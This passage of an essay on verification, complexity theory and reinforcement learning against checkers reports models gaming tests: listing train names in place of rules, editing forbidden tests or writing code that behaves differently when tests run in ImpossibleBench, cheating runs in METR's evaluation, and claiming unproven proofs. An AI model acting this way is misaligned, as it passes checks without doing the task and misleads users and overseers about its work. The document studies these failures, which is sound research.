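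This suggests that when a model seems not to check an answer, it has sometimes checked it and failed to report the result. But an internal difference is not always a sign of checking. A solution with a corrupted step is probably less likely as text, so a model could give it a lower score without following the argument. The pre-registered test still failed, so the small model could not serve as its own teacher on problems that it never solves.

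### When checking is formally no easier

Whether checking takes less work than finding depends on the problem. For satisfiability and Hamiltonian cycles, checking a proposed answer requires no proof beyond the answer itself. Three features of a problem can remove the advantage that checking has over finding.

If a problem has only one correct answer, as a sum does, anyone who can solve it can check a proposed answer by solving it and comparing. Checking is then never much harder than solving, but it may be just as hard if there is no quick test. Factoring a number also has a unique answer, but we can check it quickly by multiplying the factors. It isn't always obvious whether a quick test exists. There has been a randomised one for the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) since the 1970s, although *When Does Verification Pay Off?* states that this task has no checking shortcut. To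 check whether A × B = C, we pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. For tables with 100 rows and columns, the schoolbook product takes a million multiplications and this check takes about 30,000. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so ten repetitions with new random columns reduce the chance of missing an error to less than one in a thousand. Because this shortcut exists, the models' small gains on the task can't be explained by the mathematics lacking one.

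Finding an answer can be easier than checking one when many answers are acceptable. If one candidate in a hundred is acceptable, random guessing succeeds after about a hundred tries on average. Chandak and colleagues give the example of producing two graphs that are not the same graph with its points rearranged. This is easy because any two graphs with different numbers of lines will do. Checking an arbitrary pair is harder. Their paper overstates the difficulty by calling it NP-hard, but nobody knows a polynomial-time procedure for it. Having many acceptable answers does not always make finding easier than checking. There are infinitely many odd numbers, but checking whether a number is odd only requires looking at its last digit.

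Some answers have no known short certificate, such as the claim that a round trip is the shortest or that a formula is unsatisfiable. The difficulty is greater for claims about every possible input. A student can write a program that sorts any list, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it sorts all lists correctly. Checking a program may be far harder than writing a correct one unless it comes with a proof, which a reader can check line by line, just as a shallow circuit can check a full transcript of running products.

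### Testing the conditions or recognising an answer

A verdict is evidence of real checking if it depends on the conditions stated in the problem. By this standard, the clearest cases are Hamiltonian cycles, the Game of 24 when GPT-4 wrote out the arithmetic, and Countdown, where removing the link to the target disables the check. In all three, the model can check an answer with a few simple operations on numbers or lines given in the prompt. The larger verifier gains on satisfiability, Sudoku and mathematics suggest that models do some real checking there too, but for mathematics problems with a single answer, the gains could come from solving the problem a second time. GPT-4's direct verdicts on colourings and disguised plans do not meet this standard.

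Multiple-choice questions are particularly weak evidence, because a model may be able to pick the right option without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick answers from the options alone. It scored 83% on a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten. The correct options evidently differed from the others in some detectable way. A model that sees the question may not use these differences, but we can't tell that from its score.

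A model checking a factual answer can usually only try to recognise it, because the prompt contains nothing to test it against. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could produce the right answer. After further training on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce it sooner than the ability to recognise it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with real data. They could neither state nor recognise the right figure for old or little-reported events, could recognise but not state it for better-covered ones, and could do both for the best-covered ones. They could not do both for the winning lottery numbers from any year.

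This gap between checking and producing is real, but it has little to do with P and NP, because confirming the name of a cure involves no search and no shorter route to the answer. It resembles a person's ability to recognize a name they can't recall. Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on a new cure for the same disease. When asked for the cure, the models gave the new one, but they said both the old and new cures were correct when asked about each.

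## Training against a checker: passing the test or doing the task

When a checker only filters a model's finished answers, each mistake affects one answer. Many developers also use checkers during training, where one mistake can affect many answers because training makes the model produce more of whatever the checker accepts.

### Sampling, scoring and reinforcing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works in rounds. The model writes several answers to the same question. A program checks each one, for example by comparing the final number with an answer key or by running the model's code on test cases, and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make accepted answers more probable and rejected ones less probable. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, trace the name to the open model Tülu 3 and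 the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1. The version used for DeepSeek-R1 compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If the checker accepts two of eight answers, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If the checker accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

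Let C(x), earlier written Y(x), be the set of correct outputs for an input x, and let A(x) be the set of outputs that the checker accepts. Training raises the probability that the model's output is in A(x), but it raises the probability that the output is in C(x) only to the extent that the two sets overlap.

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts any list of numbers, and the checker runs it on [3, 1, 2], [5, 4] and [9, 7, 8]. One program sorts any list, while another stores the sorted versions of these three lists and returns any other list unchanged. Both pass all three tests and earn the same reward, although the second program fails on [2, 1].

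Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a checker that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. If p is the probability that the checker accepts an output, and q is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, then

probability of a correct output = p × (1 − q)

In the idealised model of training, p never falls, but q can rise. If p goes from 40% to 60% while q goes from 10% to 50%, the reward rises by half, but the probability of a correct output drops from 36% to 30%.

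Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect this from the training record alone. The calculation doesn't use correctness, so the record would look the same whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong. Detecting it requires checking a sample of accepted answers by other means. In the paper's experiments, one of them with a language model, a correction based on such audits reduced accepted errors and raised the share of correct answers.

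### Which errors do damage

Real checkers also reject correct answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and these had usually been rejected for differences in language, formatting or notation. Tests for programs tend instead to accept wrong answers. When researchers gave HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 29%. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) therefore overstates the accuracy of code checkers when it calls the checkers for mathematics and code exact.

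The number of errors a checker makes matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger them. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for a randomly chosen 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with correct rewards. In another study, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained a particular word, and the model's accuracy ended below 1%, compared with 86% with a sound checker.

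*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) helps to explain the difference. It kept the rate of wrongly accepted answers constant and varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. The more questions shared it, the more the model exploited it, and the effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model. Training reinforces a trick on every task where it works. By this logic, a model is unlikely to learn the three stored lists in the sorting example, since they help with no other task. This may also be why leaky programming tests did little harm in another surveyed study, where they inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems unchanged.

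For medical or scientific advice, the checker is often another model that grades answers against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak grader with a strong one. Even with the strong grader, a panel of reference models disagreed on 15% to 28% of the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied during training.

### A list in place of a rule

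*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a task whose usual checker is looser than the task. Each puzzle describes some trains and asks for a rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones, such as "every eastbound train has a red car". The usual checker tests only whether the output labels the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains by name passes, although it states no rule and couldn't be used to classify a new train.

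To catch such lists, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked the same output again, since a real rule still works after renaming but a list of names does not. On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 gave 4 outputs that passed only the original check, GPT-5 mini gave 83 at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-5 nano gave 368. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gave none. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR, but they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Two Olmo 3 models that certainly had this training produced no such outputs, while Olmo 3.1, which had more of it, produced 13.

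### Tests that contradict the instructions

A stricter experiment makes it impossible to both follow the task description and pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench and 103 algorithmic problems from LiveCodeBench, and changed the tests to contradict the written descriptions. If a function should return 4 for the input 2, the "one-off" version has a test that requires 5, and the "conflicting" version has one test that requires 4 and another that requires 5. The instructions gave the description priority over the tests, so a program that passes is in A(x) but not in C(x).

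All eight models date from 2025. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off software tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off algorithmic problems. On the conflicting software tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that behaved differently when the tests ran.

Instructions made a large difference on the algorithmic problems. The strictest instructions told models to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. On the conflicting version, they reduced GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from above 85% to 33%. High pass rates under the loosest instructions are weak evidence against the models, because those instructions asked them both to follow the description and to pass every test. But both models still had pass rates above 85% when the researchers left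 out the request to pass the tests.

On the conflicting software tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's pass rate only from 66% to 54%. When GPT-5 could also stop and refer the task to a human, the rate fell to 9%. It could evidently recognise many of the contradictions, so it had not simply misread the task. The same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate much less. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate close to zero but also made models worse at the original, possible tasks.

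Difficulty had opposite effects in the two studies. The lists of train names appeared mostly on the hardest puzzles, where finding a rule took more work. In ImpossibleBench, models passed more often on tasks whose original versions were easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model has to understand a complicated program even to get round its tests.

### One model, three scores

How capable a model appears also depends on whether evaluators count accepted outputs or correct ones. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6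 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

An invented example shows why the values differ so much. Suppose a model solves four of ten long tasks within the rules, cheats successfully on three and fails the other three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon depends on the task length at which success falls below 50%, so the evaluator's choice can move the horizon past the length of all ten tasks.

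The largest value measures how long a task can be before the environment stops accepting the model's output, while the smallest measures how long it can be before the model stops solving it within the rules. The smallest may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have succeeded without cheating if it had tried. Discarding the cheating runs left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three values robust and notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

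### From final answers to proofs

In mathematics, the usual checker compares the final answer with a key. This is close to an exact test of correctness if the user only wants the number, but if the user wants a proof, it also accepts right answers reached without valid reasoning. A solver who tests a few values and assumes that the pattern continues will often get full marks for a numerical answer without having proved anything. Such patterns can fail. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41 × 41.

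*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found this habit in reasoning models soon after training against a checker became common. Human experts graded 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which require full proofs. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven scored below 5%. Models of this kind did very well in competitions that ask only for numerical answers. The 11 graded models almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

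Some mistakes seemed to come directly from the training reward. Developers teach models to put the final answer in a box so that an answer-key checker can find it. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that the answer was all even numbers, then put only the number 2 in the box. Replacing the answer key with a model that reads the proof did not fix this at the time. When o3-mini graded its own proofs against a correct solution, it gave them 19.5 points, while human experts gave them 0.9.

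Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a model specifically to check proofs. Experts scored sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the checker's reward was larger the closer its score came to theirs. But the checker could get a high reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while reporting faults that didn't exist. They therefore trained a second checker to test whether the reported faults were real, and used its verdicts in the first checker's reward.

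They then trained a model to write proofs and assess them. Apart from a check on the format, its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of its self-assessment

A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. A worthless proof scores up to 0.24 if the model correctly describes the proof's faults, and 0 if the model calls the proof perfect.

A learned checker may still accept wrong proofs, and a model trained against it could learn to write them. Shao and colleagues had human experts grade the final proofs, which gives evidence independent of the checker. The system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. It used a lot of computation, starting with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 checks of each proof.

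*Beyond Benchmarks* (May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, a year after *Proof or Bluff?*. A jury of models graded the proofs, and the researchers then reviewed every solution by hand. *Beyond Benchmarks* also reports that models still often claim to prove false research statements. For research-level proofs, even experts lack a sharp definition of C(x). In a recent trial that Scientific American describes, paid mathematicians accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, and some proofs were borderline.

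### What a formal proof leaves open

A formal proof removes most of this judgement. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules. So for a given formal statement, A(x) and C(x) are the same set unless the software has a bug.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes such a bug in older versions of Lean. It made some proofs appear to succeed when the kernel had not fully checked them. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on the bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and a stricter checking program is now available.

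The larger gap is between the formal statement and the problem the user had in mind. In the sorting example, a user could replace the three tests with a formal requirement that the output is in ascending order for every input. The program with three stored lists would fail, because its output for 2, 1 can't be proved to be in ascending order. But a function that always returns an empty list would pass, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. The user would also have to require that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

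Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched five sets of formal problems for mistakes of this kind. Their programs produced 4,833 warnings, some for several versions of the same problem, and proved that 398 were real defects. Some defects make a true statement false. In Lean, for instance, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so (a − b) + b = a fails for a = 2 and b = 3.

Other defects make a statement too easy to prove. One problem about the smallest period of a sequence assumed that no number below N is a period. That includes 0, and every sequence matches itself after a shift of 0, so the assumption can never hold. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a solver could prove the theorem without doing the mathematics.

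If a proof still works after you replace the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one, the theorem's assumptions probably contradict each other. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) introduced this check after a formal statement about the zeros of certain integrals turned out to have contradictory assumptions. An earlier check, which translated the statement back into ordinary mathematical language, had passed the statement as faithful.

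Even careful research-level work needs such audits. For the geometry paper *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), an agent running GPT-6 Astra spent several hours looking for errors in the formal versions of earlier results that the proof used. It found one claim that was already false in the original publication and one formal statement that did not match its source. A mathematician can write a second formal statement and prove it equivalent to the first, but somebody still has to read one of them and decide whether it expresses the intended problem.

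### Whether the fault lies only in the specification

A natural objection is that a gap between A(x) and C(x) is the fault of whoever wrote the checker, and isn't evidence about how the network computes. Any strong optimiser would exploit the gap. Zhong and colleagues cite a 1998 case in which an evolutionary algorithm for landing aircraft got a perfect score by exploiting a numerical error in the simulator.

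The best evidence for the reply is an experiment by Helff and colleagues, who trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train puzzles, changing only the checker. With the loose checker, the score after renaming stopped improving after about 250 steps, but the reward kept rising. By step 500 the two were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the checker included the renaming test, the gap stayed near zero. The network's design therefore did not force it to list names. The experiment had only one run per checker and one kind of puzzle, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

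The reply is correct that these failures reveal little about a network's internal procedure. But it does not support the assumption that the model solves the user's problem, because that assumption is about outputs. A user who asks for a rule and receives a list has not received a solution, whoever is to blame. In ImpossibleBench, the written description was correct and the instructions gave it priority over the tests. If a bad specification caused those failures, it came from the models' earlier training, and the user never saw it and could not correct it.

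The checker alone does not determine what a model learns. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained eight models in an environment where they could tamper with the tests, and only two learned to do so. A shortcut can earn reward under a loose checker, but the model has to find it first, and that depends on what the model already tends to produce.

Even a perfect checker would leave some problems unsolved. Yu and colleagues found that training with an exact check of the final answer could raise accuracy on a matrix task while the written steps shrank to vague or incomplete plans. And if A(x) equals C(x) for every training question, the model cannot earn a reward for a wrong answer, but it can still learn a shortcut that works on those questions and fails on others.

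## What complexity theory can prove about the claim

Experiments show what particular models do on particular inputs. A proof can cover every network of some kind, or every input of a problem, but it needs an exact statement. "Language models solve a different problem" doesn't specify the models, the inputs or the working time. Filling in these details for 3-SAT gives statements such as these:

| Statement | Status |
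|---|---|
| For any limit on variables and clauses, some transformer that writes out its steps decides every formula within the limit | Pan and colleagues proved it |
| No transformer with chains of polynomial length decides every formula | True if P and NP differ |
| GPT-5 gives the right verdict on at least 80% of random formulas with 25 variables | An experiment can test it |
| Training on ordinary text leads to a model that decides every formula up to some useful size | Nobody has proved or refuted it |

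All four could be true at once, so settling one of them says little about the others.

### Typical inputs and promised inputs

NP-hardness is a worst-case notion. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time procedure for an NP-hard problem is right on every input, but one could still be right on nearly every input. For example, random 3-SAT formulas with 100 variables and 600 clauses have about 0.00002 solutions on average, so at most one formula in about 49,000 has a solution. A program that always answers "unsatisfiable" is right on more than 99.99% of these formulas, although 3-SAT is NP-complete.

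Success on most inputs can be defined precisely using a distributional problem, which is a problem together with a probability distribution over the inputs of each size. A heuristic algorithm with error δ gives a correct output with probability at least 1 − δ when the input is drawn from that distribution. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) defines a heuristic scheme, which provides such an algorithm for every δ. For a fixed δ, the running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A heuristic scheme finds exactly the right answer for most inputs, unlike the better-known approximation scheme, which finds a nearly optimal answer for every input.

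Any program that is always right and fast on average yields such a scheme. Suppose it takes 1,000 steps on average and δ is 1%. If it hasn't finished after 100,000 steps, we stop it and guess the answer. At most 1% of inputs can take that long, because a larger share would push the average above 1,000.

A promise problem instead requires the solver to be right on every input that meets a given condition, called the promise, and lets it output anything on the rest. With the promise that no clause has more than two literals, satisfiability becomes 2-SAT, which is in P. Other promises hardly make the problem easier. For example, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in the 1980s that satisfiability remains essentially as hard with the promise that the formula has at most one solution.

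Whether a model has solved the intended problem therefore depends on what the user intended. Someone who asks about one important formula needs the right answer for that formula. A firm that processes thousands of similar schedules may only need a heuristic, if future schedules resemble past ones. But some problems are hard even on typical inputs, so a heuristic would fail on them too. Random lists of A5 elements are hard for shallow circuits if TC0 and NC1 differ, and modern cryptography relies on problems with typical inputs that are hard to solve. Nobody has derived this kind of hardness from the assumption that P and NP differ.

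### Capturing an algorithm

A network that has learned an algorithm should keep working as its inputs grow. Davidovich and Ringel turn this idea into a definition, which they call algorithmic capture. Let T be the size of an input. A network captures a task if, for every small error rate δ, there are a starting size T0, a number of examples P0 and a constant C0 that work for every larger T. The network first trains on P0 examples of size up to T0. It then receives

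C0 × log(T / T0)

further examples of size up to T, and must be right on more than a share 1 − δ of inputs of size T. With logarithms to base 2 and C0 = 100, going from size 16 to size 32 allows 100 further examples, and going from 16 to 1,024 allows 600.

The extra examples let a network that has learned a sound procedure make the small adjustment it may still need for longer inputs, where its attention spreads over more tokens. Their number can't grow as a power of T, because the network could then learn the task again at each size.

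In experiments, the number of extra examples grew roughly logarithmically for sorting and for a copying task, in which the network repeats whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a token. For finding the shortest path between two points in a graph, the number grew at an increasing rate, even in networks with 40 layers. Davidovich and Ringel also proved that infinitely wide transformers that answer in one pass cannot capture a task if every heuristic scheme for it takes much more than T³ steps. Under a further assumption, the limit falls to about T². Finding shortest paths is within both limits, so the theorem doesn't explain why the networks failed at it.

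No finite test can establish capture, because the definition covers every size above T0. The widest range in the experiments was about 300-fold, and a curve that looks logarithmic over that range may bend later. On one task, finding a string of three tokens, the average over several runs looked logarithmic while individual runs changed slope. A failed test can't rule capture out either, because the definition might still hold with a larger T0 or C0. The experiments therefore support claims only about the sizes tested.

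Whether a network captures a task also depends on the distribution of instances. On random 3-SAT formulas with six clauses per variable, the share of satisfiable formulas shrinks towards zero as the formulas grow, so a program that always answers "unsatisfiable" meets the accuracy requirement at every large size. A network could therefore capture this task without learning any logic. Davidovich and Ringel reduce this risk by drawing graphs from a critical range where appropriate. For formulas, that range would be near 4.26 clauses per variable.

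### Families of networks and single models

Terms such as "polynomial time" and "constant depth" describe how the resources needed grow with the length of the input. A single trained model has a context window of fixed length, so it can read only finitely many inputs, and in principle a table could hold the right answer to each of them. A theorem about growth therefore cannot rule out that one model is right on everything it can read. Such a theorem applies to a family of networks, with one member for each input length, or to an idealised network that accepts inputs of any length.

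This is why the TC0 bound is compatible with the eight-layer networks that multiplied long lists of A5 elements in one pass. We would need a bound with explicit constants to predict the length at which a given model must fail, and asymptotic theorems often leave those constants out.

*How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) uses families from the start. The class P/poly contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. The circuits for different lengths can be completely different, and complexity theorists call the information that distinguishes them advice. Fortnow treats a model's weights as advice. Leading models have about a trillion weights and accept inputs of about a million tokens, so the number of weights is roughly the square of the input length. This comparison is only suggestive, because figures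 for a single input length cannot show whether growth is polynomial, and Fortnow urges caution about it.

### The best predictor of a pseudorandom string

In this framework, a model is a polynomial-size predictor. It computes the probability of each next bit from the bits before it, and gives every output a nonzero probability. It may write out steps or run code, so it can use more than one forward pass. Its training data may come from a process that is much easier to run than to predict. For example, someone could multiply two large primes and write the product followed by the factors. This takes one multiplication, but predicting the factors from the product requires factoring it, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

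A cryptographic pseudorandom generator provides an extreme case of this kind. It stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no polynomial-size circuit can reliably distinguish from coin flips. If the seed has 128 bits and the output has 1,000, the generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1000 possible strings. Someone with unlimited computing power could read the beginning of a string, try every seed and predict the rest almost perfectly. Fortnow proves that any polynomial-size predictor that fits the generator's output at least as well as coin flips do must be almost identical to coin flips.

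The proof compares the predictor's loss with that of coin flips. Let μ(x) be the probability that the predictor gives to a string x of n bits, and let

f(x) = log₂(1/μ(x)) − n

The first term is the predictor's loss on x in bits, and n is the loss from treating every bit as a coin flip. On strings from the generator, the average of f is at most zero, because the predictor fits them at least as well as coin flips do. On random strings, the average cannot be below zero, because nothing predicts coin flips better than even odds. A polynomial-size circuit can compute f, so if the two averages differed noticeably, f would distinguish the generator from coin flips. The definition of the generator rules this out, so both averages must be very close to zero. The predictor therefore does almost as well as even odds on random strings, which is possible only if it gives almost even odds itself.

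The best efficient predictor of the generator's output thus gives each next bit a probability of about one half. Its loss is about 1,000 bits per string, although a 128-bit seed determines the whole string. Better training could not noticeably reduce this loss, and nothing about the generator can be learned from the predictions. A model can therefore match the best efficient predictor without recovering the process that made the data. *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), a post about the result on the blog Computational Complexity, compares this to a coin flip, which we treat as random because the physics is too complicated to work out.

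The theorem is more relevant to text whose author knew something that a reader cannot efficiently recover, such as the factors of a product or a solution built into a formula, than to tasks that are easy to compute. It does not predict shortcuts in general. For example, a polynomial-size predictor can compute a sum, so the best one does. The theorem also does not explain why the orbit network of Vafa and colleagues did not yield Newton's law, because the force is easy to compute from the masses and the distance.

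The result also assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which nobody has proved. It describes the best fit rather than the fit that training finds, and Fortnow gives an example in which the two must differ. The data are messages encrypted with the same key, each followed by its decoded text. A predictor with the key in its weights would decode every message, but an efficient training process that found this predictor would break the cipher.

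### Repeated guesses and a perfect checker

For problems whose answers are easy to check, a model need not be right the first time. If each independent sample is correct with probability p and a perfect checker picks out the correct ones, k samples succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

The number of samples needed depends heavily on p:

| Chance per sample | Samples for a 99% chance of success |
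|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 1 in 2^30 | about 4.9 billion |

The last row describes blind guessing for a formula with 30 variables and one solution. With n variables and one solution, blind guessing takes about 2^n samples on average. A model is useful in this procedure only if its p is far above that of a blind guess, and the procedure stays feasible for larger problems only if p doesn't shrink exponentially.

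A benchmark score of 1% is an average, so p can differ between problems. If p is 2% for half of them and zero for the rest, 459 samples per problem would solve almost all of the first half and none of the second. The checker also has to be very accurate. At p = 1%, a checker that accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones would accept about as many wrong answers as right ones.

### Does a search prompt reach NP?

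Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking the Unsolvable* that transformers can decide exactly the problems in NP if the prompt includes worked examples of a search, with failed branches and backtracking. Their theorem assumes that the successful path has polynomial length. With ordinary chains of thought of polynomial length, transformers can decide only problems in P.

The proof that the prompt is enough for every problem in NP relies on each "yes" answer having a short certificate, so there is a short text that contains the certificate and the steps that verify it. But the model won't necessarily write that text. NP can also be defined using nondeterministic machines, imaginary devices that accept an input if any one of their possible paths accepts it. A language model follows only the paths it samples. If a formula with 100 variables has one solution, a model that picks values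 at random finds it on average once in 2^100 attempts.

Xia and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their classification depends on "the length of the specific path, not the effort to find it". They add that an exhaustive search for the path may take exponentially many tokens. By this standard, a program that guesses an assignment by flipping coins and then checks it would also reach NP.

The other half of the proof, which shows that the prompt gives no more than NP, has a related problem. It treats the successful path as a certificate and checks it by rerunning the model to confirm each token. This assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same text, so it writes only one text for each input. If the whole text has polynomial length, an ordinary computer can generate it in polynomial time, and the problem is already in P. If the text also contains exponentially many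 tokens from failed branches, those tokens were part of the model's input when it wrote the successful path, so the path alone is not enough to reproduce its behaviour.

The theorem's limit probably also holds for models that sample their answers at random. Suppose a model with short chains found a solution to every satisfiable formula of length n with a probability of at least 1 in n². An ordinary computer with a source of random numbers could then run the model repeatedly, check the results and solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, with a small chance of error. Most complexity theorists believe that this is impossible.

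The paper's experiments support the more modest conclusion that a good prompt can raise p. Xia and colleagues tested two models from 2025 on 100 trip-planning problems at the hardest level of a benchmark. With their thinking modes on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 4% to 40% and Qwen3 from 0% to 30% when the prompt showed a search instead of just problems with solutions. On vertex-cover problems, Claude improved from 2% to 31%, but Qwen3 reached only 2%. Repeated sampling also helped. Without its thinking mode, Claude solved 3% of the trip-planning problems with one answer and 9% with the best of three, close to the 8.7% the formula gives.

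### What a checker can save

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, study how many times a program must call a language model to obtain an acceptable string. They confirm that easy checking doesn't imply easy generation. For example, it is easy to check that a few numbers add up to a given total, but choosing numbers from a list to reach that total is NP-hard. Generation remains hard even if the model gives every possible choice some probability.

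Meeting even a trivial condition can take a very large number of calls to the model. Suppose a string of D bits must contain an even number of ones and be a string the model could write. The model picks the first D − 1 bits at random, then chooses the last bit to make the number of ones odd, except after one secret beginning, when it makes the number even. A program has to find that beginning by trial and error. Botta and colleagues put the expected number of calls at 2^(D−1) or more. A search in random order would take about half that many on average, which is still exponential in D.

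A checker that can judge unfinished strings may greatly reduce the number of model calls needed. Suppose that the only acceptable string is D zeros and each model call picks one bit at random. Generating whole strings until one passes takes D × 2^D calls on average, or about 32 billion for D = 30. If the checker reports after each bit whether any acceptable string begins with the bits chosen so far, two calls per bit are enough on average, or 60 in total.

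This saving depends on how quickly the checker can judge an unfinished string. For a string of zeros, this is trivial. For a formula, the checker would have to decide whether any solution extends the values chosen so far, which is as hard as satisfiability. A fast checker can reject a partial assignment once it breaks a clause, but this leads to the kind of backtracking search that solved F, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

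Checkers for unfinished text are imperfect in practice, because developers have to train them. Botta and colleagues trained one for a model that writes test cases for Python functions. It improved accuracy and efficiency when the program could erase the model's last few tokens after a rejection.

### When a chain of thought is a certificate

A correct chain of thought resembles a certificate because it leads a reader to the answer. But a certificate must also fail to convince the reader when the answer is wrong. An ordinary chain of thought does not guarantee this, since models can write plausible chains for false answers.

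This guarantee depends on the checker as much as on the text. For instance, a list of running products is a certificate only if the reader checks every row.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to convince a checker with this guarantee. The model gives an answer and then responds to questions from a verifier, a fast program that people write for the task and prove sound. The verifier must meet two conditions. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince it of a correct answer. Soundness means that for every input, every wrong answer and every prover, however powerful,

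P(verifier accepts the wrong answer) ≤ s

where s is a small number. A model is self-proving if it usually gives a correct answer and convinces the verifier of it. How often the model succeeds is an average over a distribution of inputs, but soundness holds for each input. A user with one particular question can therefore rely on an accepted answer, which a high average score alone would not justify.

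Their experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. A short proof exists for this problem. To show that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, a prover can supply the multipliers −1 and 3. The verifier confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that

−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. No multipliers would justify a wrong answer. For example, 12 fails because it does not divide 30, and 3 fails because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

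Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 6.7 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Learning to prove answers lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. After training on accepted proofs alone, the model gave a correct answer without a valid proof in 38.5% of cases, so finding the answer and proving it were clearly separate skills. With intermediate steps in the training data, this share fell to 1.9%. A user who keeps only the proven answers from the model trained with intermediate steps gets a correct answer 96.7% of the time and no answer otherwise. The proven answers are correct however the network finds them, even by an unreliable shortcut,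 because a sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

The method needs a sound verifier for each task, and the definition assumes that every input has exactly one correct output. A theorem from 1990 shows that, even without a short certificate, a fast verifier can become convinced that a formula is unsatisfiable by asking a prover a series of random questions. However, the prover may need an enormous amount of computation to answer them.

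### Arguments that models must fail

Other authors have tried to prove that language models cannot perform certain tasks at all. *Hallucination Stations*, by Sikka and Sikka, counts operations. A forward pass over N tokens takes on the order of

N² × d

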